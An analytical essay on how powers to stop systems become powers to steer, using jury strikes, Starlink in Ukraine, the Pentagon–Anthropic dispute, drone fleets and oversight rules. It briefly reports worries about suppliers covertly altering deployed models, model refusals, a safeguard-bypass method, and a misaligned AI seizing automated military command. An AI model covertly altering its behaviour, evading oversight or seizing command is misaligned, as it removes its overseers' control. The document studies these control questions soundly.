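Lawyers in most American courts can remove a limited number of jury candidates without proving bias. They make these removals, called peremptory strikes, after questioning the candidates. A lawyer can't choose who joins the jury, because another member of the same pool replaces anyone removed. But a lawyer who uses enough strikes against one group can largely determine the jury's composition.

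Curtis Flowers stood trial six times for the murder of four people at a furniture shop in Winona, Mississippi, in 1996. The same lead prosecutor, Doug Evans, handled every trial. The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) sets out what he did with his strikes:

| Trial | Strikes against Black candidates | Jury | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 5 Black candidates | 12 white | Conviction, later reversed |
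| 2 | All 5, but the judge disallowed one strike | 11 white, 1 Black | Conviction, later reversed |
| 3 | 15, using every available strike | 11 white, 1 Black | Conviction, later reversed |
| 4 | 11, out of 11 strikes used | 7 white, 5 Black | No verdict |
| 5 | No record of race | 9 white, 3 Black | No verdict |
| 6 | 5 of 6 Black candidates | 11 white, 1 Black | Conviction, later reversed |

Where records exist, the prosecution used its strikes against 41 of the 42 Black candidates it could have struck. All four juries with at most one Black member convicted Flowers, and the other two did not reach a verdict. Six trials are too few to show that jury composition caused the difference, and the evidence was not identical each time, but the pattern explains why a prosecutor might care about strikes.

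A cap on strikes protects a group only if the group has more candidates than the other side has strikes. At the first trial, five strikes were enough to produce an all-white jury. At the fourth, the prosecution had too few strikes to remove every Black candidate, so five served. As with the drones and the harbour, keeping out a small group takes few stops, so a cap gives small groups the least protection, even though they need it most.

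The other limit is a duty to give reasons, which the Supreme Court introduced in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). If the defence can point to signs of racial discrimination, the prosecutor must offer a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. The duty proved easy to satisfy. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), where the prosecutor had objected to one man's long hair and beard, the court held that the reason need not be plausible when the prosecutor offers it, although the judge may disbelieve it afterwards.

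At Flowers's sixth trial, the judge accepted the prosecution's reasons. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction nine years later, by seven votes to two, because it looked beyond the individual reasons to the earlier trials and the prosecution's questioning. The prosecution had asked 145 questions of the five Black candidates it struck and 12 of the eleven white jurors who served. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that there were ample other grounds for striking the candidates, such as knowing members of Flowers's family or having been sued by the shop. The state dropped the charges in 2020, after Flowers had spent about 23 years in custody.

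A duty to give reasons is weak if a judge reviews each strike separately, because a prosecutor can usually find some reason to remove one prospective juror. It works better when the judge can compare many strikes, but that record takes time to accumulate. Some states have therefore gone further. Under a rule Washington State adopted in 2018, a judge must reject a strike if an objective observer could view race as a factor, whatever the lawyer intended. Arizona abolished peremptory strikes from 2022. Abolition also means that defense lawyers can no longer remove prospective jurors whom they suspect of a bias they can't prove.

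### Refusing to extend Starlink and cutting it off

Starlink provides satellite internet, and Ukraine's army has relied on it since Russia invaded in February 2022. SpaceX, which runs the network, can switch off a single terminal or deny service across an area. It doesn't command any Ukrainian unit, but the army can't easily carry out an attack that depends on Starlink in an area without service.

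People often confuse two accounts of events in 2022. The first concerns a Ukrainian attempt to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with unmanned boats. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally stated that Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the boats then lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk denied this, saying that service there had never been active and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything". He said he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he did not want the company to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction and wrote that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, but it did not.

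In this version, SpaceX refused to start something rather than stopping something in progress. The boats would have failed either way, but a commander who knows where coverage ends can plan around the boundary, whereas a sudden cut-off can strand units already moving. The Ukrainians evidently didn't know about the boundary, so the refusal felt like a cut-off to the people operating the boats.

The second account does describe a cut-off. In July 2025, Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told a SpaceX engineer in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was pushing Russian troops back. According to Reuters, at least a hundred terminals lost service, Ukrainian troops lost contact with their drones and artillery, and an attempt to surround Russian forces in the town of Beryslav failed. A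 SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate and pointed to an earlier statement that the company was fully committed to providing service to Ukraine. In March 2025, Musk had said that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine or use them as a bargaining chip.

Reuters' sources were anonymous, and at least some of the outages that soldiers reported that autumn may have a benign explanation. SpaceX blocked service in Russian-held territory so that Russian troops could not use it. Ukrainian soldiers who advanced faster than the company moved the boundary would lose their connection without anyone ordering it. But this would not explain an order to switch off working coverage, which Reuters described and SpaceX disputes.

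SpaceX has acknowledged a narrower restriction. Gwynne Shotwell, its president, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones, because it had never intended the service as a weapon. Two later measures changed who decides. In June 2023, the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, and Isaacson reported that Musk had given the US military full control over some of the equipment. In early 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a list of verified terminals, and Ukrainian officials reported that terminals in Russian hands had stopped working. The list made it possible to block individual devices instead of whole areas. This interferes less with Ukrainian units near the front, but whoever controls the list can now also cut off some of those units and not others.

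### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In Ukraine, the provider ran the network that the army used. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company had handed over its product, and the two sides disagreed about whether the company could still interfere. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had been using versions of Anthropic's Claude models built for national security. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

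On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said he would designate it a supply-chain risk. The evidence is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's order ending the first of two lawsuits, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

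The government's central document was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model or "alter the behavior of the model" in the middle of military operations. These powers differ a great deal. A company that could only disable the model would have stop authority, which it might use selectively by waiting for an operation it disliked, but it could not make the model recommend another target. A company that could alter the model's behaviour during an operation would have something close to retasking authority. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the ability to cut off access doesn't by itself let anyone change what the model does.

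Michael based his case partly on Anthropic's past conduct. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, its leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government pointed out that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals while using Claude. In March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the model before or during an operation. The government later argued instead that even if Anthropic could not reach a model already in use, it might deliver a secretly altered update. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the government's broader concern, arguing that a supplier of critical military AI creates operational uncertainty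 if it reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic answered that once it had delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what the military asked it to do. The restrictions on use were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. A deployed model did not change by itself, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers would test any replacement before anyone used it. The disease-control agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation in question. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

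The government did not rebut the evidence about access, and in a later filing it said that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". This greatly weakens the claim that Anthropic could disable a model delivered in this way during an operation. The concern about updates is harder to dismiss. A supplier chooses how to train each new version, and a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the Pentagon decides whether to install the version, so the supplier can't choose when to intervene through an update. Judge Rita Lin noted that many suppliers of military software could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, and that the government had not discussed in its record why its tests would miss hidden biases.

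On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but it could not impose these penalties.

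The government won the second case, which concerned a designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and that the majority did not require a bad motive. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", although they had no reason to doubt that its intentions were noble.

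Training a model to refuse some requests resembles selective stopping, but the supplier sets the refusals before delivery and can't aim them at a particular operation. The appeals court's majority treated even this power as a risk that the Pentagon could lawfully remove. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

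The appeals court had already declined in April to pause the designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in wartime military procurement. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and prohibit contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government.

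Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the three-judge panel had overlooked evidence of retaliation (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

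The two sides also favored different limits on Anthropic's influence. Anthropic had offered separation, in which it would deliver the model, keep no access to it and let the customer test each replacement. The Pentagon chose exclusion, which removes any influence Anthropic might have but also removes a model that Hegseth himself had credited with "exquisite capabilities".

### An order that stopped everyone

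The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models was too broad, the opposite of the problem with Wisconsin's veto, which let Evers strike single digits. According to Perez, Anthropic could carry out an order against foreign nationals only by shutting out everyone.

The shutdown cut off users the order wasn't meant to cover. If a tenth of users were foreign nationals, it cut off nine other people for each person the government wanted to exclude. Requiring proof of nationality would have made the stop more precise, but Anthropic would have had to collect and check identity documents from people the order didn't apply to. This would also have given Anthropic a new way to select users by nationality, which it or a government could later use for other purposes.

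The classifier that ended the suspension avoided this because it blocked a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, whoever used it. But if the classifier misses some versions of the method, the stop is too weak, and if it blocks harmless requests that look similar, the stop is again wider than its purpose, though by far less than a complete shutdown.

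## Which limits keep a power to stop from becoming a power to steer?

A more precise stop does less unnecessary damage, but it also gives whoever controls it more outcomes to choose from. Many stops involve this trade-off, and Anthropic would have faced it if it had checked its users' nationality.

We can measure how much choice a stop gives by counting the distinct patterns in which someone can use it and taking the base-2 logarithm. The result is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of patterns. The table shows the results for a fleet of twenty survey drones.

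| What the operator can stop | Distinct patterns | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet, at one fixed moment | 2 | 1 |
| Four groups of five, at one fixed moment | 16 | 4 |
| The whole fleet, at any minute of an hour | 61 | 5.9 |
| Single drones, but at most two, at one fixed moment | 211 | 7.7 |
| Single drones, at one fixed moment | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Single drones, each at any minute of an hour | about 5 × 10<sup>35</sup> | 119 |

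An operator who may ground at most two of the twenty drones can ground none, any one, or any of 190 pairs, for a total of 211 patterns. Timing also adds patterns. An operator who can only stop all the drones together, but at any minute of an hour, has more patterns to choose from than one who can stop four groups separately at one fixed moment.

### Why the number of bits is a ceiling

Different patterns of stops can lead to the same result. In the swarm whose survivors move up to refill the most important positions, only the number of halted drones matters in the ideal case. With twenty drones, that leaves 21 possible results, or 4.4 bits instead of 20. Similarly, picking one of sixteen drafts is a 4-bit choice, but best-of-16 sampling shifts a model's output by at most about 2.6 bits.

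What the stopper knows sets another limit. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured control by how far it reduces a system's entropy, meaning the uncertainty about the system's state. They compared controllers that act blindly (open-loop control) with controllers that first observe the system (closed-loop control), and proved that

Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> ≤ Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> + *I*(*X*;*C*)

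The left-hand side is the reduction in entropy that an observing controller achieves. Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> is the largest reduction that blind control can achieve, and *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* specifies that this maximum is over all starting distributions, not just the actual one. *I*(*X*;*C*) is the mutual information between the system's state *X* and the controller's choice *C*, which is the number of bits that each reveals about the other. Each bit of information therefore adds at most one bit of control.

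In their simplest example, a system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Flipping it without knowing the state leaves the state as uncertain as before. A controller that knows the state can flip a 1 and leave a 0 alone, so the system always ends in state 0. This uses one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty.

To prove the general result, Touchette and Lloyd treat the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. The system's own entropy can then fall by an extra amount equal to the information that the controller shares with it at the start.

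For the drones, the mutual information cannot exceed the number of bits in the operator's choice, which is why coarse stops limit steering. It also cannot exceed the information the operator has about the drones' headings. Suppose each drone is equally likely to be heading north or south, and the operator can judge each heading with 80% accuracy. Each judgement provides 0.28 bits, so the operator has only 5.6 bits of information about the fleet, even though the controls allow a 20-bit choice. With 95% accuracy, the operator would have 14.3 bits.

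The formula also explains why an all-stop can be useful to an operator who knows almost nothing. Landing all twenty drones removes all uncertainty about where they will fly next, and the operator can do it without knowing where any of them was going. A designer can therefore keep a strong emergency stop while restricting the information that steering depends on.

The theorem covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results on physical entropy for repeated actions, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) mentions that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the result to other measures of cost. But bits do not measure what is at stake, since a single bit can decide whether a missile destroys a city.

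### Coarser units

The most direct way to reduce the number of patterns is to let the operator stop only large units. The main drawback is that this also stops parts that have nothing wrong with them. If one drone in a fleet of twenty is faulty, stopping the whole fleet also grounds the nineteen good ones.

This loss also affects when stopping makes sense, because operators usually have to act on a suspicion. Suppose a faulty drone would do a hundred times as much harm as cancelling one good drone's flight. If stopping the suspect means grounding *k* drones, including the suspect, the operator should stop them when the chance of a fault is above *k*/101.

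| Smallest unit the operator can stop | Good drones lost with one faulty drone | Chance of a fault that justifies a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | 0 | 1% |
| A group of five | 4 | 5% |
| The whole fleet | 19 | 20% |

An operator who has only an all-stop should therefore let a drone with a 15% chance of being faulty keep flying, which an operator who can stop drones individually should never do. The all-stop prevents steering partly by making the operator reluctant to use it, so some of the accidents it was meant to prevent will happen.

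How much a coarser stop limits steering depends on how the designer forms the groups. Suppose twenty drones are split evenly among four sites. If each group of five shares a destination, the operator can choose which sites the fleet visits just as well with four group stops as with twenty individual ones. If every group contains drones bound for all four sites, stopping one group hardly changes the mix of destinations. But with mixed groups, the operator has to stop safe flights to deal with a local danger. If fog covers the harbour, for example, keeping every drone away from it means grounding all four groups.

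With AI agents, the coarse option is to accept or reject only finished runs. Steering a 20-step task then takes about a million runs instead of about 40 proposals, but a harmful step has already happened by the time anyone can object. This may be acceptable for an agent that drafts text in an isolated workspace, but not for one that can transfer money.

Someone who can only stop everything at once can still steer by threatening to do it. A person with the power to ground the whole fleet can tell its owner to keep all the drones away from the harbour or lose every flight. If the owner complies, the threat has worked as a command, and limiting how selectively the person can stop flights doesn't prevent this. Musk's promise that Starlink would never use its terminals in Ukraine as a bargaining chip addressed the same possibility. Threats are less convincing if the person making them would also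 lose from the stop.

### Caps and bans on retries

A cap limits how many drones the operator can stop, but not which ones. An operator limited to two stops cannot ground the fifteen drones bound for the other three sites. But two stops are enough to exclude a site that only two drones were going to visit, to tip a close vote or to make the swarm reassign a task. Caps on jury strikes have the same weakness.

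The operator regains choice quickly as the cap rises. A cap of five stops allows 21,700 patterns, or 14.4 bits, and a cap of ten allows 19.2 bits, nearly as many as with no cap.

The limit makes the fleet less safe when more drones fail than the operator may stop. If each of the twenty has an independent 5% chance of a fault, there is a 7.5% chance that three or more will fail. A separate all-stop can cover those cases and adds only one pattern to the 211. It is also the right response to the most worrying kind of multiple failure, a software error shared by the whole fleet.

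A ban on retries and replacements doesn't limit the number of stops, but it prevents the stopper from using them to make a wanted result more likely. If that result has a base rate of 10%, a stopper gets it 65% of the time with nine retries, 19% with one, and 10% with none. The stopper can still block other results, for example by stopping an AI model whenever it raises a certain subject or a drone whenever it heads for the harbour.

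Such a ban makes false alarms much more harmful. If every refusal ended the run, one false alarm from Anthropic's automatic check would end a coding session that now usually continues by another route. In a search-and-rescue swarm, a ban on replacements would leave the halted drone's sector unsearched.

A designer may be able to keep the repair while removing the operator's influence over it. If a random draw decides which drone takes over a halted drone's sector, the operator can no longer send a particular drone there by halting its rivals. Flights will be longer, since the nearest drone will often lose the draw. For agents and filters, a small allowance of retries is a similar compromise, because it leaves room for occasional mistakes but still makes it hard to hold out for a rare output.

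### Fixed checkpoints and early decisions

If the operator may use an all-stop only at four checkpoints in an hour, the number of patterns falls from 61 to 5, or from 5.9 bits to 2.3. The operator can no longer wait for the exact moment when the flight path, the score or the price looks best. Drug trials use planned looks at the data for the same reason.

Checkpoints do not limit what the operator can choose at each one. With separate stops for each drone, a single checkpoint still allows a million patterns. Checkpoints also reduce safety, because a fault can continue unchecked until the next one. If checkpoints are fifteen minutes apart and a drone flies one kilometre a minute, a faulty drone covers 7.5 kilometres on average before anyone may stop it, and up to 15. An emergency all-stop between checkpoints would solve this, but it would also let the operator choose the timing again, at least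 for the fleet as a whole.

A stricter rule requires stoppers to decide before they can see who would benefit. It removes the advantage of a currency dealer who watches the price before accepting a trade, or of someone who sees a coin toss before claiming that the connection failed. Under Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, the stopper's choice then contains no new information about the outcome, so the stopper can do no better than blind control. A stopper who knows in advance which way a process tends can still use that knowledge. For example, an operator who expects windy afternoons to push drones north can cancel afternoon flights before the software assigns any destinations.

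An early deadline for deciding whether to stop suits lotteries and trades much better than emergencies, because an emergency stop exists so that somebody can react to what has just happened. In Gu and Zhu's example, such a deadline would remove the late chance to refuse that made safe releases possible.

Operators can commit to a rule, such as landing any drone whose motor exceeds a certain temperature, instead of committing to individual decisions. The rule can respond to new information without giving anyone discretion when it is applied. But whoever writes the rule can still steer with it. If the drones that fly north carry heavier cameras and run hotter, a low limit will ground them more often than others.

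### Showing the stopper only hazards

Designers can also withhold the information an operator would need to steer. The operator's screen might show battery charge, motor temperature and whether there are people underneath, but not the drone's owner or destination. If hazards are equally common on every route, the operator cannot tell from these readings where a drone is going. The operator can still ground any drone, but cannot use that power to favour a destination.

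Hazard readings usually carry some information about where a drone is going. Suppose half the drones are heading north and half south, and the system flags 30% of the northbound drones as hazardous, compared with 10% of the southbound ones. A flag then gives the operator a weak hint about the drone's destination. The flags for all twenty drones together contain about 0.9 bits of information about where they are going, out of a possible 20.

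The restriction blocks the mechanisms that depend on knowing destinations or proposals, including choosing who arrives and silencing one side of a vote. It does not help if the operator can learn the destinations another way, such as by looking out of the window. Whoever decides what counts as a hazard also gains some power, because adding a false warning to a drone's readings has much the same effect as stopping it.

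Some safety decisions require the same information that allows steering. Nobody can judge whether an attack is lawful without seeing the target, and a person who reviews an AI model's answers for dangerous advice has to read them. Restricting this information is more practical for detecting mechanical faults than for judging what a system is trying to do.

### Several keys, a charge or a written reason

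An organisation might let any one person trigger the all-stop but require two people to agree before stopping a single drone. A thief or a disloyal employee with one key could then end the mission but could not steer it by choosing which drones to ground.

The second key also creates a new veto. If two drones are faulty, one heading north and the other south, a key-holder who agrees to stop only the northern one influences which drone arrives. Requiring any two keys out of three reduces this problem, because no single person can block a stop that the other two want. It can also make the stop more reliable. If each key-holder has an independent 90% chance of responding in time, two particular people will both respond 81% of the time, while at least two out of three will respond 97% of the time. The organisation has to keep three people on duty, and if fewer than two respond, it can only ground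 all twenty drones.

Requiring multiple keys doesn't help if the key-holders want the same thing. For example, two employees of a company that would profit from keeping drones out of the harbour provide little check on each other.

Charging for stops discourages casual use, much as penalties for missed blocks discourage manipulation of Ethereum's random number. A charge works poorly when the honest user has less to gain from a stop than the dishonest one. Suppose each stop costs $1,000. An honest operator thinks there is a 40% chance of a drone crash that would cost him $2,000. A stop would save him $800 on average, so he lets the drone fly. A rival who gains $2,000 by keeping that drone away from the harbour pays the charge and stops it.

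If the operator gets the $1,000 back whenever an inspection finds a fault, the stop costs the honest operator $600 on average, so he will use it. The rival still pays the full charge for grounding a sound drone, and still makes a profit. A charge can therefore limit small and frequent manipulation, but it is least effective when a single stop is worth a lot. A larger charge would deter the rival too, but it would make operators hesitate more when a danger is real but uncertain.

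Requiring operators to give reasons avoids this problem if they can do so after the stop, since they then lose no time in an emergency. The US Department of Defense recently imposed a similar requirement on officials who approve counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a memo signed on 28 September 2026, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and the rejection goes to a joint task force. If an approval authority does not answer within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the secretary's office. Without such a deadline, an official could refuse a request without explanation by never replying.

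The memo is meant to speed up approvals and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Having to explain only refusals makes approval the easier choice. That may be what the Pentagon wants, but the same rule would be dangerous for an emergency stop, because a tired operator might avoid the paperwork by letting a suspicious drone continue.

It would also miss half of the behaviour that matters, because a person who steers by stopping must also let some things continue, including some that should have been stopped. A reviewer who reads twenty explanations for grounding northern drones may find all twenty convincing and never learn that twenty southern drones with the same faults kept flying. The trials of Curtis Flowers showed the value of looking at many decisions together, since courts found it hard to recognise discrimination when they considered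 one juror at a time.

### A stop can itself be an action

The limits above assume that a stopped unit does nothing, but a drone carrying a heavy parcel falls on whatever is underneath when its motors are cut. Someone who can only stop the drone, but can do so in any of sixty minutes, can therefore choose among sixty places along the route for the drone and parcel to land.

Stopping can also do harm by ending a unit's work. If each of twenty drones guards a gate, halting one leaves its gate unguarded. A burglar's accomplice needs only one stop, so even a cap of one would not prevent the burglary. Coarser units make the problem worse here, because an all-stop leaves every gate unguarded.

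Military defences have the same problem. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may have to stop if it mistakes an airliner for a target, but each real missile it fails to engage may hit a ship. Someone who could halt the interceptors one at a time could choose which ships the enemy hits. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) makes the general point in its definition of failure, which says that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

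Designers therefore have to choose what a unit does after a stop as carefully as they choose who may stop it. A drone with a parcel might hover until the ground below is clear and then land, and a guard drone might stay at its gate until a replacement arrives. Both procedures take time, and the second requires spare drones. A unit that is already malfunctioning may also be unable to land or hand over its post as planned.

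The operator has less to choose from if the designer fixes in advance how a drone responds to a stop command, though the timing can still matter, as it does for the falling parcel. The best response depends on the circumstances, but letting the operator choose it gives the operator more control. If each drone can continue, land, hover or fly home, the operator has four options per drone and 40 bits for the fleet, twice as many as before. Flying home is also a new destination, so the operator would have a limited power to retask the drones.

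### Testing records for one-sided stops

Selective stopping can leave a statistical trace even when each stop looks reasonable. Suppose an operator has stopped 40 drones over a year, and the owner of a northern site suspects bias against flights to the north. If hazards fall evenly on both sides and each stop is independent of the others, the number of northern stops should behave like the number of heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 30 or more is

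(1/2<sup>40</sup>) ∑<sub>*k*=30</sub><sup>40</sup> C(40, *k*) ≈ 0.0011

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 40 stops. That is about one in a thousand, so a count this high would justify an investigation. It would not prove bias, because an honest operator might produce the same count under other conditions.

| Conditions under an honest operator | Chance of 30 or more northern stops out of 40 |
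|---|---|
| Hazards fall evenly and independently | 0.1% |
| 60% of hazards are in the north | 3.5% |
| Eight storms each ground five drones, all on the same side | 14% |

Storms have such a large effect because they reduce 40 separate decisions to eight. An auditor would have to count each storm, software fault or other shared cause once, not once per drone.

The auditor's choice of comparison can also produce a false alarm. The one-in-a-thousand figure applies only if the auditor named the northern side before looking at the data. If an imbalance on either side would count, the chance of a false alarm doubles, and if the auditor also tries twenty unrelated ways of dividing the flights, such as by owner or by camera, it rises to about 4%. Checking after every stop and raising the alarm at the first striking result would also make a false alarm more likely, as repeated looks at the data do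 in a drug trial.

A careful operator can also pass the test easily. An operator who aims 60% of stops at the north will reach the threshold of 30 only 3.5% of the time, and one who aims 75% there will reach it only 58% of the time. No count of this kind can detect an operator who acts impartially all year except for one stop that decides the flight that matters.

A log of every hazard, including those that led to no stop, would make the test much stronger. Suppose the log shows 50 hazards on each side, and the operator stopped drones in 30 of the northern cases and 10 of the southern ones. If the operator had chosen the 40 cases without regard to side, an excess of northern stops at least this large would occur about once in 24,000 times. The auditor would still need to check whether the northern hazards were more serious and whether the operator could influence what went into the log.

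Such records may not exist. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But without monitoring after deployment, an auditor would have little chance of finding out which hazards an operator had ignored.

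### What existing rules require

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee a system, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't define a safe state, set a time limit for reaching it, or require that anyone be able to halt one part of the system while the rest continues.

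Another clause of Article 14 requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This allows a person to correct one bad decision without shutting down a useful system. But it also allows a recruiter using a system that ranks job applicants to disregard its recommendations only when they favour women. Article 14 does not limit such selective use, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, may.

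Article 14 does require two people in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The requirement makes a false match less likely to harm anyone, but it also gives each reviewer a veto, which a rule requiring two people to stop would not. A reviewer who confirms matches for some groups and not for others can influence whom the authorities pursue.

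Directive 3000.09 is more specific about what should stop. An autonomous weapon must complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security think tank, writes that the 2012 version limited only the duration. The 2023 version added the geographic limit and allowed for others.

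The smallest thing that can be stopped is a single engagement, and a limit set beforehand triggers the stop. When the weapon ends an engagement automatically, nobody can choose at the last moment to spare one target and hit another. If the weapon instead requires the operator's input, the operator can make that choice by approving one engagement and refusing the next. Commanders can also steer in advance by drawing the permitted area around the targets they want.

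For weapons that run under an operator's supervision, the Department of Defense requires a design that lets the operator terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This sets a standard for the result but no fixed time limit. The interface must also give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions, but the Department doesn't specify how fine-grained that control should be.

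The directive has more detailed rules about choosing targets than about stopping attacks. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of them, that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that even this boundary can be unclear. If the tanks in a formation scatter before a swarm reaches them, the definition doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt them down one by one. An operator who could recall individual drones would then have to decide which tanks still belonged to the target.

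These gaps will matter more if people increasingly supervise attacks that AI systems start. In June 2026, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* described a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, that envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, according to the doctrine, a human initiates them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Just Security reported in July that a White House memorandum had told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

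Given twenty proposed attacks, a person who must approve each one and a person who can only veto them can both let through any combination. The two arrangements differ when the person is late, distracted or out of contact. If no response arrives, every attack goes ahead under a veto rule and none does under an approval rule. An approval rule therefore lets an enemy who can jam individual drones choose which attacks to stop.

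The same weapon can be used with either kind of human control. Just Security reports that the defence company Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort.

Forethought, a research organisation, has published proposals on how much of an automated force one person or machine should be able to control. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, worries that as machines replace officers and soldiers, one hack, coup or misaligned system at the top could take over a decisive share of the force. In a human chain of command, many people can question, delay or refuse an order, and each can hold back only a small part of the force. Automation could remove these many small powers to stop.

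He draws three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. Integrity of command ensures that the force obeys only genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one person or machine in the chain of command can reach. Soundness of command checks the orders themselves, for example by requiring several parties to commit the force or by letting those further down the chain refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

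Torges is mainly concerned with someone seizing the power to command, but containment would also limit selective stopping. If four nodes each control five of the twenty drones, a thief who captures one node has 5 bits of choice instead of 20. Containment restricts which drones the thief can stop, but not when. It also conflicts with an all-stop, which has to reach the whole fleet. A designer who wants both has to make an exception for one channel that reaches every drone and can only stop them, and that channel needs especially good protection against thieves.

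Narrow grounds for refusal would also limit selective stopping. A subordinate, human or machine, that may refuse only unlawful orders has less room to choose among targets than one that may refuse for any reason. Someone still has to decide whether each order is lawful, and a biased decision-maker could use those decisions to steer.

Torges expects militaries to adopt integrity and containment fairly willingly, because both protect the commander's control. Soundness of command meets more resistance because it restricts the commander, who typically has to agree to it. Limits on selective stopping probably divide the same way. Commanders have good reason to keep thieves and outside suppliers from choosing which drones to halt, but much less reason to accept a cap, a second key or an audit on their own stop orders.
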